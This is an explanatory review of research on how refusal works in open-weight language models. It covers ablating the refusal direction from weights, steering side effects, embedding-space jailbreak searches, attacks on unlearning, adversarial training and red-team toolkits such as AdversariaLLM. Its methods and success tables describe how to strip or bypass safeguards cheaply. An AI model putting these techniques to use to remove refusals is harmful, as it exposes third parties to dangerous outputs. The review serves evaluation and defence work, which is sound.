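The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They credit their co-author Panickssery with the idea of extracting a linear refusal direction. They also note that the multiple-choice vectors changed refusal when a model chose between options but not when it wrote long replies.

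Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between their mean activations at every layer, for each formatting token between the user's instruction and the reply. From these many candidate vectors, they kept the one for each model that performed best on a separate validation set. Ablating it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to change as little as possible.

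They did this for 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write it back, the models refused less often and gave unsafe replies. Adding the vector at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

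The researchers scored each reply twice, first by searching for typical refusal phrases and then by using Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier to check for unsafe content. The phrase search alone would have been misleading, because damaged models can produce nonsense, which contains no refusal phrases.

Anyone who has the weights can make ablation permanent by editing them so that no layer writes along the refusal direction. This is mathematically equivalent to ablating the activations. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5. The edited models scored about as well as before on most tests. Llama 3 70B, for example, went from 91.2% to 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. Scores dropped consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects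 that models refuse to discuss.

The researchers then tested edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Edited model | ASR with system prompt | ASR without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
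| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its system prompt in place, the edited Llama 2 70B hardly ever complied, even though it had lost the supposed mechanism of refusal. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's contains very little, but further tests suggested that the wording alone did not explain the gap. Arditi and colleagues argue, correctly, that the figures without the system prompt are more relevant to a white-box attacker, who can delete it. But the operator of a product normally keeps the system prompt, and the product's users can't edit the weights, so neither column estimates what those users could achieve.

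An adversarial suffix is a string, found by an optimisation procedure and usually meaningless to a human reader, that causes a model to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues compared activations for 128 harmful requests on their own, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction when the suffix was random, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads (units within the attention layers) that normally contribute most to this direction had shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix.

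This fits Panickssery's hypothesis, since a typed string and an internal edit both suppressed the same direction. But the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues also describe their work as an existence proof, and say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### How many directions refusal has

"Mediated by a single direction" could mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that a model has only one such direction. Evidence since 2024 mostly supports the first claim, at least for harmful requests, and contradicts the second.

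*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for refusal directions and found families of directions that can each control refusal, which they call concept cones. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different token positions. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Ablating the refusal direction may therefore stop a model from refusing without removing its representation of harm.

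In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of refusal vectors through three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In two of these, they compared vectors made by the difference of means and by two kinds of training. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), but the vectors acted through nearly the same internal connections, which may explain how different vectors can do the same job. About a tenth of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, and a set of connections found with one vector also worked for the others.

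The vectors also had little effect on where the models directed their attention. When Cheng and colleagues fixed all the attention scores (the matches between queries and keys) at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. The adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B, by contrast, worked at least partly by redirecting attention. A steering vector and a prompt may therefore weaken refusal in different ways, and a fix for one might not stop the other.

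Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person, such as the cereal question. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

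Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. They used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that each model refused exactly half of each kind without steering. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones, whichever of the 11 directions it was steered along. How it refused depended on the direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

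They conclude that all the directions work like one control knob. The figures above are weak support for this, because any two directions will look alike once the model refuses almost everything. Their tests at lower strengths, where refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together, are better evidence. One exception is the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed the refusal rates (50% and 47%) at the strength reported for Qwen 7B.

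Ablation gave less uniform results. Removing the general safety direction stopped only 12.5% of previous refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 8B and 1.8% in Gemma. These figures are hard to reconcile with the statement by Joad and colleagues that refusals of safety-related prompts collapsed under the same ablation, or with the strong effects in the 2024 study. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% of refusals, respectively. If the numbers hold up, removing one direction can stop most kinds of refusal, provided that the data used to find it include them.

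Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many directions are needed to steer refusal. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction can both induce and suppress it and adding more directions helps little. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and counted steering as successful only if the reply was also coherent.

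Refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional by this definition, and several different directions worked about equally well. The single direction still suppressed refusal despite an instruction to decline harmful requests. But in the Llama 2 results the system prompt restored most refusals, so the protection from a system prompt seems to vary with the model.

Wang and colleagues had less success removing refusal in general. They told the models to refuse every request, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion, and then tried to remove that behaviour by ablating five directions. This had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. They conclude that refusal on instruction has a richer geometry than refusal for safety. But they derived the safety directions from contrasting requests and the general ones from contrasting replies, so the second procedure may simply find worse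 directions.

Some researchers report that removing several directions works better than removing one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal, reports that removing each extra direction also reduces the model's capacity, and that the existence of many refusal directions does not prove that an attacker must remove them all. A red team that succeeds with one vector has shown that the model's refusals are fragile, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that they are robust, because a better vector, or several, might have worked.

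### Why refusal training leaves a narrow target

Refusals tend to start the same way, with "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps concentrate refusal in so few directions. The evidence comes from OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters whose developers also released versions from successive stages of training.

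During refusal training, the model learns to predict the first token of a refusal after a harmful request. Each example pushes the activations in a direction that makes this token more likely. If the token is always the same, the direction is similar for every example, whatever the request is about.

Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank, a number that indicates over how many directions a set of vectors is effectively spread. It is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line. For the first tokens in a set of training refusals it has a simple form:

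$\text{stable rank} = 1 / f_{\max}$

where $f_{\max}$ is the share of the most common first token. If all 80 refusals in a set begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If half do, it is 2, and with four openings in equal shares it is 4.

Before chat training, OLMo 2 rarely refused, and ablation had almost no effect on it. After the first stage of chat training, it had a working refusal direction. In the finished model, the activations on harmful requests had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3 when measured from the average activation on harmless requests.

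To test the explanation, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. One copy learned refusals with a single opening, and others learned 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Training stopped once a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all the copies had similar refusal rates before ablation. With more varied openings, the stable rank of the activations rose, and ablating one vector removed fewer refusals.

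This suggests an easy way to make refusals harder to remove, but the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of attack. Labunets did not test ablating several vectors, which an attacker would try next, and thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model.

### Steering that changes safety by accident

Many people steer models for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as making them less sycophantic. Li and colleagues tested whether this affects safety. They made vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, applied them to six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. Some runs used the request alone, and others put it in one of two simple jailbreak templates.

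Steering alone usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with a jailbreak template, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. In one case, Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4% of the harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a jailbreak template to the steering raised this to 80%.

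The traits' names predicted the effect of steering poorly. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems, which sounds risky, made the models harder to jailbreak. The angle between the trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. Vectors that pointed away from refusal raised the jailbreak success rate, and vectors that pointed towards it lowered it. Under one of the templates, this angle accounted for at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

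This correlation could have other causes, so Li and colleagues also removed the refusal component from the steering vectors and applied what was left. The effect on the success rate consistently shrank, which is good evidence that the overlap with refusal causes much of the change. The result also suggests a simple precaution for anyone who ships a steered model.

### From notebook to toolkit

IBM's AI Steerability 360 library includes CAA among its methods. Miehling and colleagues divide every activation-steering method into four parts. An estimator computes the vector from data, a selector picks the layer, a transform makes the change, and a gate controls whether the change is applied at each step. In CAA, the estimator takes a difference of means, the transform adds the vector, and the gate applies the change at every step. Panickssery's notebook contained much the same steps.

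Their worked example applies a sycophancy vector to Llama-2-7b-chat, the same model she used. In the prompt, a fictional researcher gives her view of her field and asks whether the model agrees with a claim. Without steering, the model agrees. After the toolkit subtracts the vector, the model replies that it is just an AI assistant without personal opinions, then gives some general information. Miehling and colleagues call this response more balanced.

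That reply is much like the disclaimers that Panickssery was trying to suppress. Li and colleagues found that sycophancy vectors point away from the refusal direction, so subtracting one should push a model towards refusal. The steered model may have become less sycophantic partly because it became more likely to refuse. One reply isn't enough to tell, but a user could check by measuring both sycophancy and how often the model refuses harmless questions.

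In another example, Miehling and colleagues made a small Qwen model pay more attention to the instructions in its prompt, testing a range of strengths. They scored whether it obeyed the instructions and used a separate model to rate the quality of its replies. As the strength increased, obedience improved up to a point and then declined, while quality fell throughout.

The library reports scores on the tasks and metrics the user chose, and the paper describes no overall safety grade. Some scores are easy to verify, such as whether a reply contains 500 words, but the quality rating is only as reliable as the model that produced it. Miehling and colleagues warn that steering may also change behaviour the user didn't think to measure, as the jailbreak results for unrelated traits illustrate.

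*vauban* is an open-source package for Macs with Apple processors, built around the refusal direction. It can measure this direction in an open-weight model, show how strongly a prompt activates it at each layer, steer the model along it, or remove it from the weights. The package also includes defences. One steers the model only when an activation crosses a threshold, and another rewrites or blocks suspicious inputs.

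Its hardening check estimates whether someone has trained the model to resist removal of the refusal direction. It reports a yes or no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an "effective rank", and it treats a rank above 1.5 as a sign of hardening. That threshold looks low if effective rank is similar to the stable rank that Labunets measured, though the two terms can refer to different formulas. The finished OLMo 2 model had no special hardening, but its stable rank was about 1 to 3 on different sets of harmful prompts, and ablating one vector still removed many of its refusals.

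The other output is the audit function's overall risk label, which is "critical", "high", "medium" or "low". The audit combines jailbreak prompts, an attack on the model's embeddings, a map of what the model refuses and a test of defences. The project's package description cites no outside validation for the label or the 1.5 threshold, and it doesn't explain how much each test contributes to the label.

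The label also combines attacks that a product's users could carry out with one that requires access to the model's weights. The audit reports separate success rates for the jailbreak prompts and the embedding attack, along with the individual findings, and these are more informative than the label. To validate the label, someone would have to run the audit on a range of models and check whether those rated "high" failed more often than those rated "low" when independent testers attacked them.

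## Embedding-space attacks: searching inputs that no one can type

The embedding attack in vauban's audit dates back to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Schwinn and three colleagues identified such attacks as a threat to open-weight models. A year later, Schwinn and colleagues tested a working method on seven open-weight models and published the code on GitHub.

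### How the search works

The tester adds a few extra vectors after the embeddings of a harmful request. These vectors can take any values. She also chooses a target, an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is a guide", which contains none of the harmful content. The search keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts only the extra vectors until the model is likely to begin its reply with the target. The tester hopes the model will then continue with the harmful content.

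Each step of the search follows the rule

$v_{t+1} = v_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(v_t))$

where $v$ stands for the extra vectors and $L$ is the loss, which gets smaller as the target gets more likely. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient $\nabla L$, so every number in the vectors moves by the same small amount $\alpha$.

Searching over tokens takes much more computation than searching over free vectors. In the three-token toy vocabulary of A, B and C, suppose the gradient at B points towards (0.7, 0.6). A tester with free vectors takes a short step that way, recomputes the gradient and repeats. A tester restricted to tokens has to jump to A or C, and the gradient at B is a poor guide to what happens that far away. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known token search, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model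 on many candidates to see which ones help. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are two million possible single replacements at each step, while the continuous search updates all 20 vectors at once.

Schwinn and colleagues compared their attack with four text attacks, using requests from HarmBench. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAIR has a language model rewrite them, and the adaptive attack relies on a template that someone has to design for each model. Two of the target models had been trained with circuit breaking, which is meant to make a model resist attacks.

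| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B, circuit breaking | Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 65.5% | 61.0% | 7.5% | 23.3% | 0% | 1,332–1,405 s |
| AutoDAN | 89.5% | 93.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 213–256 s |
| PAIR | 89.5% | 87.5% | 34.5% | 11.2% | 0% | 250–271 s |
| Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 100% | no template | no template | 1,996–2,216 s |
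| Embedding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.1–1.4 s |

The embedding attack was about a thousand times faster than GCG. It also reached a 100% success rate on Llama 3 70B, although the search ran for ten times as many steps on the two models with circuit breaking.

These were individual attacks, which fit a new set of vectors to each request. A universal attack fits one set of vectors to many requests by minimising the average loss across them. Schwinn and colleagues fitted such vectors on half of the requests and tested them on the other half. The success rate was 91.6% on Llama 2 and over 96% on both models with circuit breaking. The usual way to remove refusals from an open-weight model is to fine-tune it to comply. On Llama 2, fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps, and the universal attack matched that after nine steps.

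Rounding the finished vectors to the nearest tokens did not produce a working text attack, but Schwinn and colleagues found an indirect way to get one. They used a universal embedding attack to make Llama 2 write jailbreak prompts, which it normally refuses to do. These prompts, 200 for each request, had a success rate of 43.6%.

### When an attack counts as a success

In the 100% figures, a request counts as broken if the judge found a harmful reply at any of 20 checks spread over the search. An earlier version of the study also reported a stricter measure, based only on the reply at the first step where the model produces the target. Schwinn and colleagues found a large difference between the two measures for individual attacks on Llama 2.

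| Extra vectors | First time the target appears | Any of 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| 20 | 68.5% | 100% |

The gap arises because the search optimises only the opening of the reply. A model can begin with "Sure, here is a guide" and then refuse or write nonsense, and each further check is another chance for it to continue as the attacker hoped. The choice of measure mattered much less for the other three models in that comparison, where the stricter measure already gave 93% to 98%. Searching for longer could also turn a success into a failure. With 20 universal vectors on Vicuna, 97.7% of requests succeeded at some check, but only 71.2% did at the final step.

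Counting any success is reasonable when the question is whether a model can be made to produce something at all, because someone who holds the weights can read 20 replies and keep the best. It is less suitable for comparing attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) points out that GCG normally gets credit only for its final prompt, and that trying all the intermediate prompts as well makes an attack strictly stronger. If GCG had one chance per request in the table above and the embedding attack had 20, the counting explains some of the difference in success rates but none of the difference in speed.

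More checks also mean more chances for a false success, as with the repeated trials in Dreadnode's test. The earlier version was especially prone to this because it counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The published version used HarmBench's trained judge and still found a 100% success rate, so the phrase list can't have been the main reason for the high figures.

At each check, the model wrote 100 tokens following the request, the extra vectors and the target. This suggests that the testers supplied the agreeable opening themselves, even at steps where the model would not have produced it. Supplying an opening is itself an attack, called prefilling, and Beyer and colleagues found that it often has a much higher success rate than a plain request. This makes it harder to tell how much the vectors add, and Schwinn and colleagues don't report a run with the opening but without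 the vectors, which would show the difference.

The replies were not necessarily useful either. In one published example, Llama 2 was asked about getting away with murder and answered with advice on fraud. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the answers were correct. They found that attacked replies had lower perplexity than ordinary ones, meaning that the text was more predictable to the model, and they take this as a sign that the attack had not damaged the writing. But repetitive text is also predictable, and *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) reports that long embedding searches often end in repetition.

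### Questioning models trained to forget

The same method can test unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as personal data that someone has asked a company to delete. Developers usually test unlearning by asking the model about the deleted material only once. Schwinn and colleagues argue that if unlearning has really worked, no attempt should reveal the material.

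The main model tested was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 generated 55 questions, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right keyword. The target for each question was an affirmative opening that did not reveal the answer, and the search was given no other information about the answer.

They also tried a multi-layer version, in which the software converts the vectors from every layer into tokens, not just those from the last, in case a layer holds an answer that later layers suppress. Including all the layers raised the score, although the first 16 contributed nothing.

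| Model and method | Chances per question | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, plain question | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, plain question, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, universal attack, last layer | 100 | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, universal attack, all layers | 100 per layer | 30.9% |

Two earlier methods that also read the intermediate layers recovered only 7.2% and 9.0%.

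Schwinn and colleagues stress how close the attacked model's 30.9% is to the original model's 34.5%. But the original model had one chance per question and the attacked model had at least a hundred, so the comparison overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered. With a hundred chances, the original would probably have scored higher too. When the researchers combined the attack with repeated sampling, they reached 38.2%, which is higher than the original model's score even though unlearning surely added no knowledge of Harry Potter.

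Repeated sampling also did slightly better than the attack on the last layer, and it needs no access to the weights. Most of the recovery could therefore have come from asking the plain question many times at a well-chosen temperature. However, the vectors made each attempt more productive. In the earlier version of the study by Schwinn and colleagues, attempts averaged 9.7% correct answers when the attack had triggered the opening, compared with 3.6% for sampling.

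The individual answers are better evidence than the totals. Under attack, the unlearned model named Hogsmeade as the village near Hogwarts and Aragog as Hagrid's giant spider. Neither the questions nor the openings contained these names, and the model is unlikely to have guessed them, so they must have come from the weights. The fine-tuning had made this knowledge harder to reach without erasing it.

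The test can't measure how much knowledge was left in the model. When a question goes unanswered, the answer may have been removed, may never have been in the model, or may still be there for a better search to find. The keyword rule is also lenient. One reply gave the three-headed dog's name as a series of emojis before "Fluffy", and it counted as correct. Running the same attack on a model that wasn't trained on the books would show how often a keyword turns up by chance.

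A second test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, which a model can't have learned in its original training. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on these facts, then used two standard methods to make it unlearn 1% of them. They scored the replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26. The attacks raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54. Universal vectors worked about as well on questions they had not been fitted to.

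This rules out knowledge from other sources, but a reply can share many words with the correct answer and still get the fact wrong. The study again lacks a comparison with a model that never learned the facts and was attacked in the same way. The scoring is also unclear. The study reports taking the lowest score among several replies, which is an odd choice for a worst-case test, so "lowest" may be a mistake for "highest".

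The weakest evidence comes from a third experiment, which Schwinn and colleagues call preliminary, on recovering training data from Llama 3 8B. They fitted universal vectors to 527 pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book, then tested whether the vectors helped the model continue 100 other sentences. The overlap with the real text rose from 0.11 to 0.22. But because the training targets came from the book, the vectors may simply have carried its names and style into the test.

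### What a size limit would add

Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on how far the extra vectors could move, because they wanted to find the worst behaviour a model was capable of. As a result, the attack can't rank models by safety. It succeeded on 100% of requests to both Vicuna and the Llama 3 model with circuit breaking, whereas PAIR succeeded on 89.5% of requests to Vicuna and none to the Llama 3 model. That difference would matter to anyone choosing a model for a product.

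Research on image classifiers usually limits the perturbation. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, so that the picture still looks the same to a person. The equivalent for a language model is to add a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request and require

$\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$

for some radius $\epsilon$. In the three-token vocabulary, the closest tokens are 1 apart. With $\epsilon$ = 0.3, a perturbed B is always nearer to B than to A or C, so rounding the vectors gives back the original request.

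A tester could then raise the radius gradually and record where each model fails. Two models that both fail completely when the perturbation size is unlimited might fail at very different radii, and the one that failed at the larger radius would be more robust in this sense. The earlier version of the study described the link between perturbation size and robustness as an open question.

The radius would not be directly comparable between models, since they store their embeddings at different scales. If a developer doubled every embedding and had the model halve them at the first step, the model would behave identically, but the radius at which it failed would double. Dividing the radius by the typical distance between neighbouring tokens would correct for this difference in scale.

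Even with a limit on perturbation size, the test would not measure safety against text attacks, because a typed jailbreak replaces or adds whole tokens, which changes the input far more than a small limit would allow. A model might refuse a request under every small perturbation and still comply with a role-play prompt. It might also fail under a small perturbation even though no text attack works on it.

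Limiting the search may also make the attack work better. On the Harry Potter questions, larger perturbations were associated with less fluent text and fewer correct answers, and adding more free vectors lowered the success rate. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a search with enough freedom finds vectors that produce the target and little else. In the 2024 study of clipped inputs, capping the input values raised the success rate from 62% to 83% in one setting.

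### Training a model against perturbations

Because the continuous search is so fast, developers can also run it during training. Xhonneux and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the attack, developed this as continuous adversarial training in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). The general form of the objective is

$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta)\right]$

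The inner search looks for the perturbation within the radius that does the most damage. The outer search changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives a safe reply despite that perturbation. A second term, computed on ordinary conversations, is meant to keep the model useful.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied this to six models and then attacked them with text. Training took less than 17 minutes per model. They ran each jailbreak prompt five times and averaged the results, which is stricter than counting a prompt as successful if it works once in five runs. They measured usefulness as the share of comparisons the model won against an older OpenAI model, with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

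| Model | GCG success, before → after | PAIR success, before → after | Usefulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
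| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

So training on inputs that nobody can type also protected the models against text attacks, including PAIR's rewritten prompts. But it also cut the share of comparisons Mistral won from 91% to 16%, and a model that has become that much worse at ordinary tasks may resist jailbreaks partly because it does few things well.

Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why the protection carries over. They study a linear transformer, a simplified model that learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input, and prove an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters those examples. The main term of this limit is proportional to

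$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}$

where $\epsilon$ is the radius used in training and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how strongly the embedding table can shrink its inputs. A larger radius gives a lower limit. How far this applies to a real chat model is uncertain, and the experiments don't settle it, because all six models trained with the same radius of 0.05.

The theory also suggests that the embedding table should neither stretch nor shrink its inputs too much, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for uneven stretching. Vicuna's usefulness after training rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, though attacks on it also succeeded slightly more often. Llama 3.1's usefulness fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. Fu and Wang credit the penalty with a better balance between safety and usefulness. But in the same runs they also cut the weight on the safety term from 0.5 to 0.1, which could preserve usefulness on its own,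 and changing the strength of the penalty made little difference. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives the most difficult perturbed examples more weight in training and leaves the search for them unchanged.

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation from the embeddings to the activations of hidden layers, where it can create states that no input would produce. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Casper, Schulze, Patel and Hadfield-Menell in which training a model with continuous attacks improved its robustness to kinds of attack absent from its training. Testing on new kinds of attack is more demanding than repeating the training attack, but it still covers only the attacks someone thought to try. The models with circuit breaking had resisted nearly every attack in their developers' evaluation, including latent-space attacks,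 but the unlimited embedding search later broke them on every request.

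## AdversariaLLM: how the tool changes the measured result

To compare an embedding attack with GCG or PAIR, a researcher has to run them all on the same models and requests, with the same judge. The original code for such attacks is often in separate repositories, each with its own way of formatting conversations and counting successes. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents an open-source toolbox that combines the attacks. Its developers, Tim Beyer and others at the Technical University of Munich, also corrected errors in existing code, and the corrections changed some success rates.

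### What the toolbox contains

The toolbox has twelve attacks, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, Crescendo and the embedding search, plus a baseline that sends each request unchanged. The embedding search has an optional limit on how far the vectors may move. Each attack saves its results in the same readable format, including the exact tokens or embeddings the model received at every step. Users can later apply a different rule for counting successes to the saved replies without repeating the attack.

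Three of the toolbox's six datasets (HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) contain harmful requests. Two others, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a tester who used only harmful requests could mistake a useless model for a safe one. The sixth dataset supplies harmful and harmless prompts for computing a refusal direction.

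Tests of attacks and tests of over-refusal need the same settings. Suppose a developer has trained a model to resist attacks under one system prompt, but the model also refuses many harmless questions under that prompt. If a tester measures attacks with this prompt and over-refusal with another, the model may look both safe and helpful even though it isn't both under either prompt.

A companion package, JudgeZoo, provides 13 judges from earlier studies and works without the main toolbox. Four give a general-purpose model written scoring instructions, eight are models trained to classify replies, and one filters out false positives. JudgeZoo warns users when their settings differ from those of the original study, such as when they use a different model as judge. This makes it easier to repeat a study's scoring, but the original judge may have been inaccurate.

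The AdversariaLLM paper compares its toolbox with garak, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and PandaGuard. Of the five, only AdversariaLLM offers over-refusal tests, embedding attacks and evaluation over many sampled replies. The comparison leaves out PyRIT and Inspect, which the paper cites elsewhere.

The toolbox mainly supports open-weight models because many of its attacks need the weights. It also assumes that any defences are part of the model, so testers can't yet add an outside defence such as an input filter.

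### Tokens that merge at a boundary

A token search such as GCG can return a token sequence that no typed text would produce, so most tools convert each candidate to text and back into tokens, and reject it if the tokens change. But earlier tools checked only the suffix that the attack adds, whereas the model receives that suffix between the request and the formatting markers.

The tokens that a suffix search tests can differ from those the model receives when someone types the same text. For example, the Llama tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" would spell the same word (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). If a request ends in "peng" and the search proposes a suffix that begins with "uin", the suffix may pass the check on its own, but the model receives "p" and "enguin" when someone types the full text. To catch such mismatches,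 AdversariaLLM tokenizes the entire conversation at once, including the formatting markers, and checks the whole sequence.

This error is easy to miss because models can read text split in unusual ways. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested models on splits the models had never seen in training. Stronger models tended to cope better, but all of them did worse the more the split differed from the standard one. An impossible token sequence can therefore look like an ordinary successful attack. The split may even cause the success, since *Adversarial Tokenization* reports that unusual splits can get harmful requests past a model's refusals without changing the wording. An attack that depends on such a split may stop working when someone types it.

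AdversariaLLM checked how common the problem is in 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. Its filter rejected 56.4% of them as impossible to type, while the filter in an existing tool, nanoGCG, rejected 54.7%. The older filter therefore let through a further 1.7% of all candidates that were impossible to type, or about four per run. On average, these were nearly 4% of the candidates it accepted, and in some cases up to 15%.

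The stricter filter affected 94% of the runs. A run can include a few impossible candidates and still end with a prompt that someone could type, so the share of earlier GCG results that were wrong could be lower than 94%. The developers don't report how often an impossible candidate became the final prompt.

*AdversariaLLM* reports a success rate up to 28% higher than that of existing implementations on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm. The stricter filter should, if anything, lower the rate, because it removes some apparent successes. The developers also fixed other errors, such as misaligned spaces and faulty end-of-turn markers. Such errors may cause the search to optimise a prompt for a slightly different input from the one the model receives, which makes the prompt less effective. Fixing them probably explains most of the increase, but the developers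 don't give a separate figure for each fix.

The paper's text also doesn't state whether the 28% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. A starting rate of 50% would rise to 64% in the first case and 78% in the second. The 28% is the largest improvement reported, so it shouldn't be used to correct older results. Either way, errors in a testing tool had made some models look safer than they were.

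### Chat templates and batches

A chat template is the set of markers that software puts around each message to show who is speaking. AdversariaLLM loads models through a widely used Hugging Face library, and its developers found that some of the templates there differed from those the models' makers use. Some models also had incorrect end markers or the wrong limit on conversation length. Refusal training uses a particular format, so a test in another format may measure behaviour that the model's usual users would never see.

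Some templates insert the current date, so the same test gives the model a different input the next day. AdversariaLLM stores the complete token sequence so that later users can spot such changes. It also makes users choose explicitly how to store the model's numbers, because rounding them to save memory can affect robustness.

Batching is another source of error. To save time, the software runs several prompts together and pads the shorter ones to the same length. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, it should give the same reply to a prompt in a batch as it gives when the prompt runs alone. With the library's standard function, Llama 3.1 8B's replies matched only 19% of the time. The developers' replacement raised this to 71%. They say that the differences were much larger than rounding errors would explain.

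A single changed token near the start of a reply can turn a refusal into compliance, because the model continues from what it has already written. The outcome of an attack could therefore depend on which other prompts are in the batch. AdversariaLLM doesn't report how much this changes success rates, but it does measure how many tokens, on average, a batched reply shares with the reference before they diverge.

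| Model | Standard function | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 0.5 | 110.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.3 | 52.2 |
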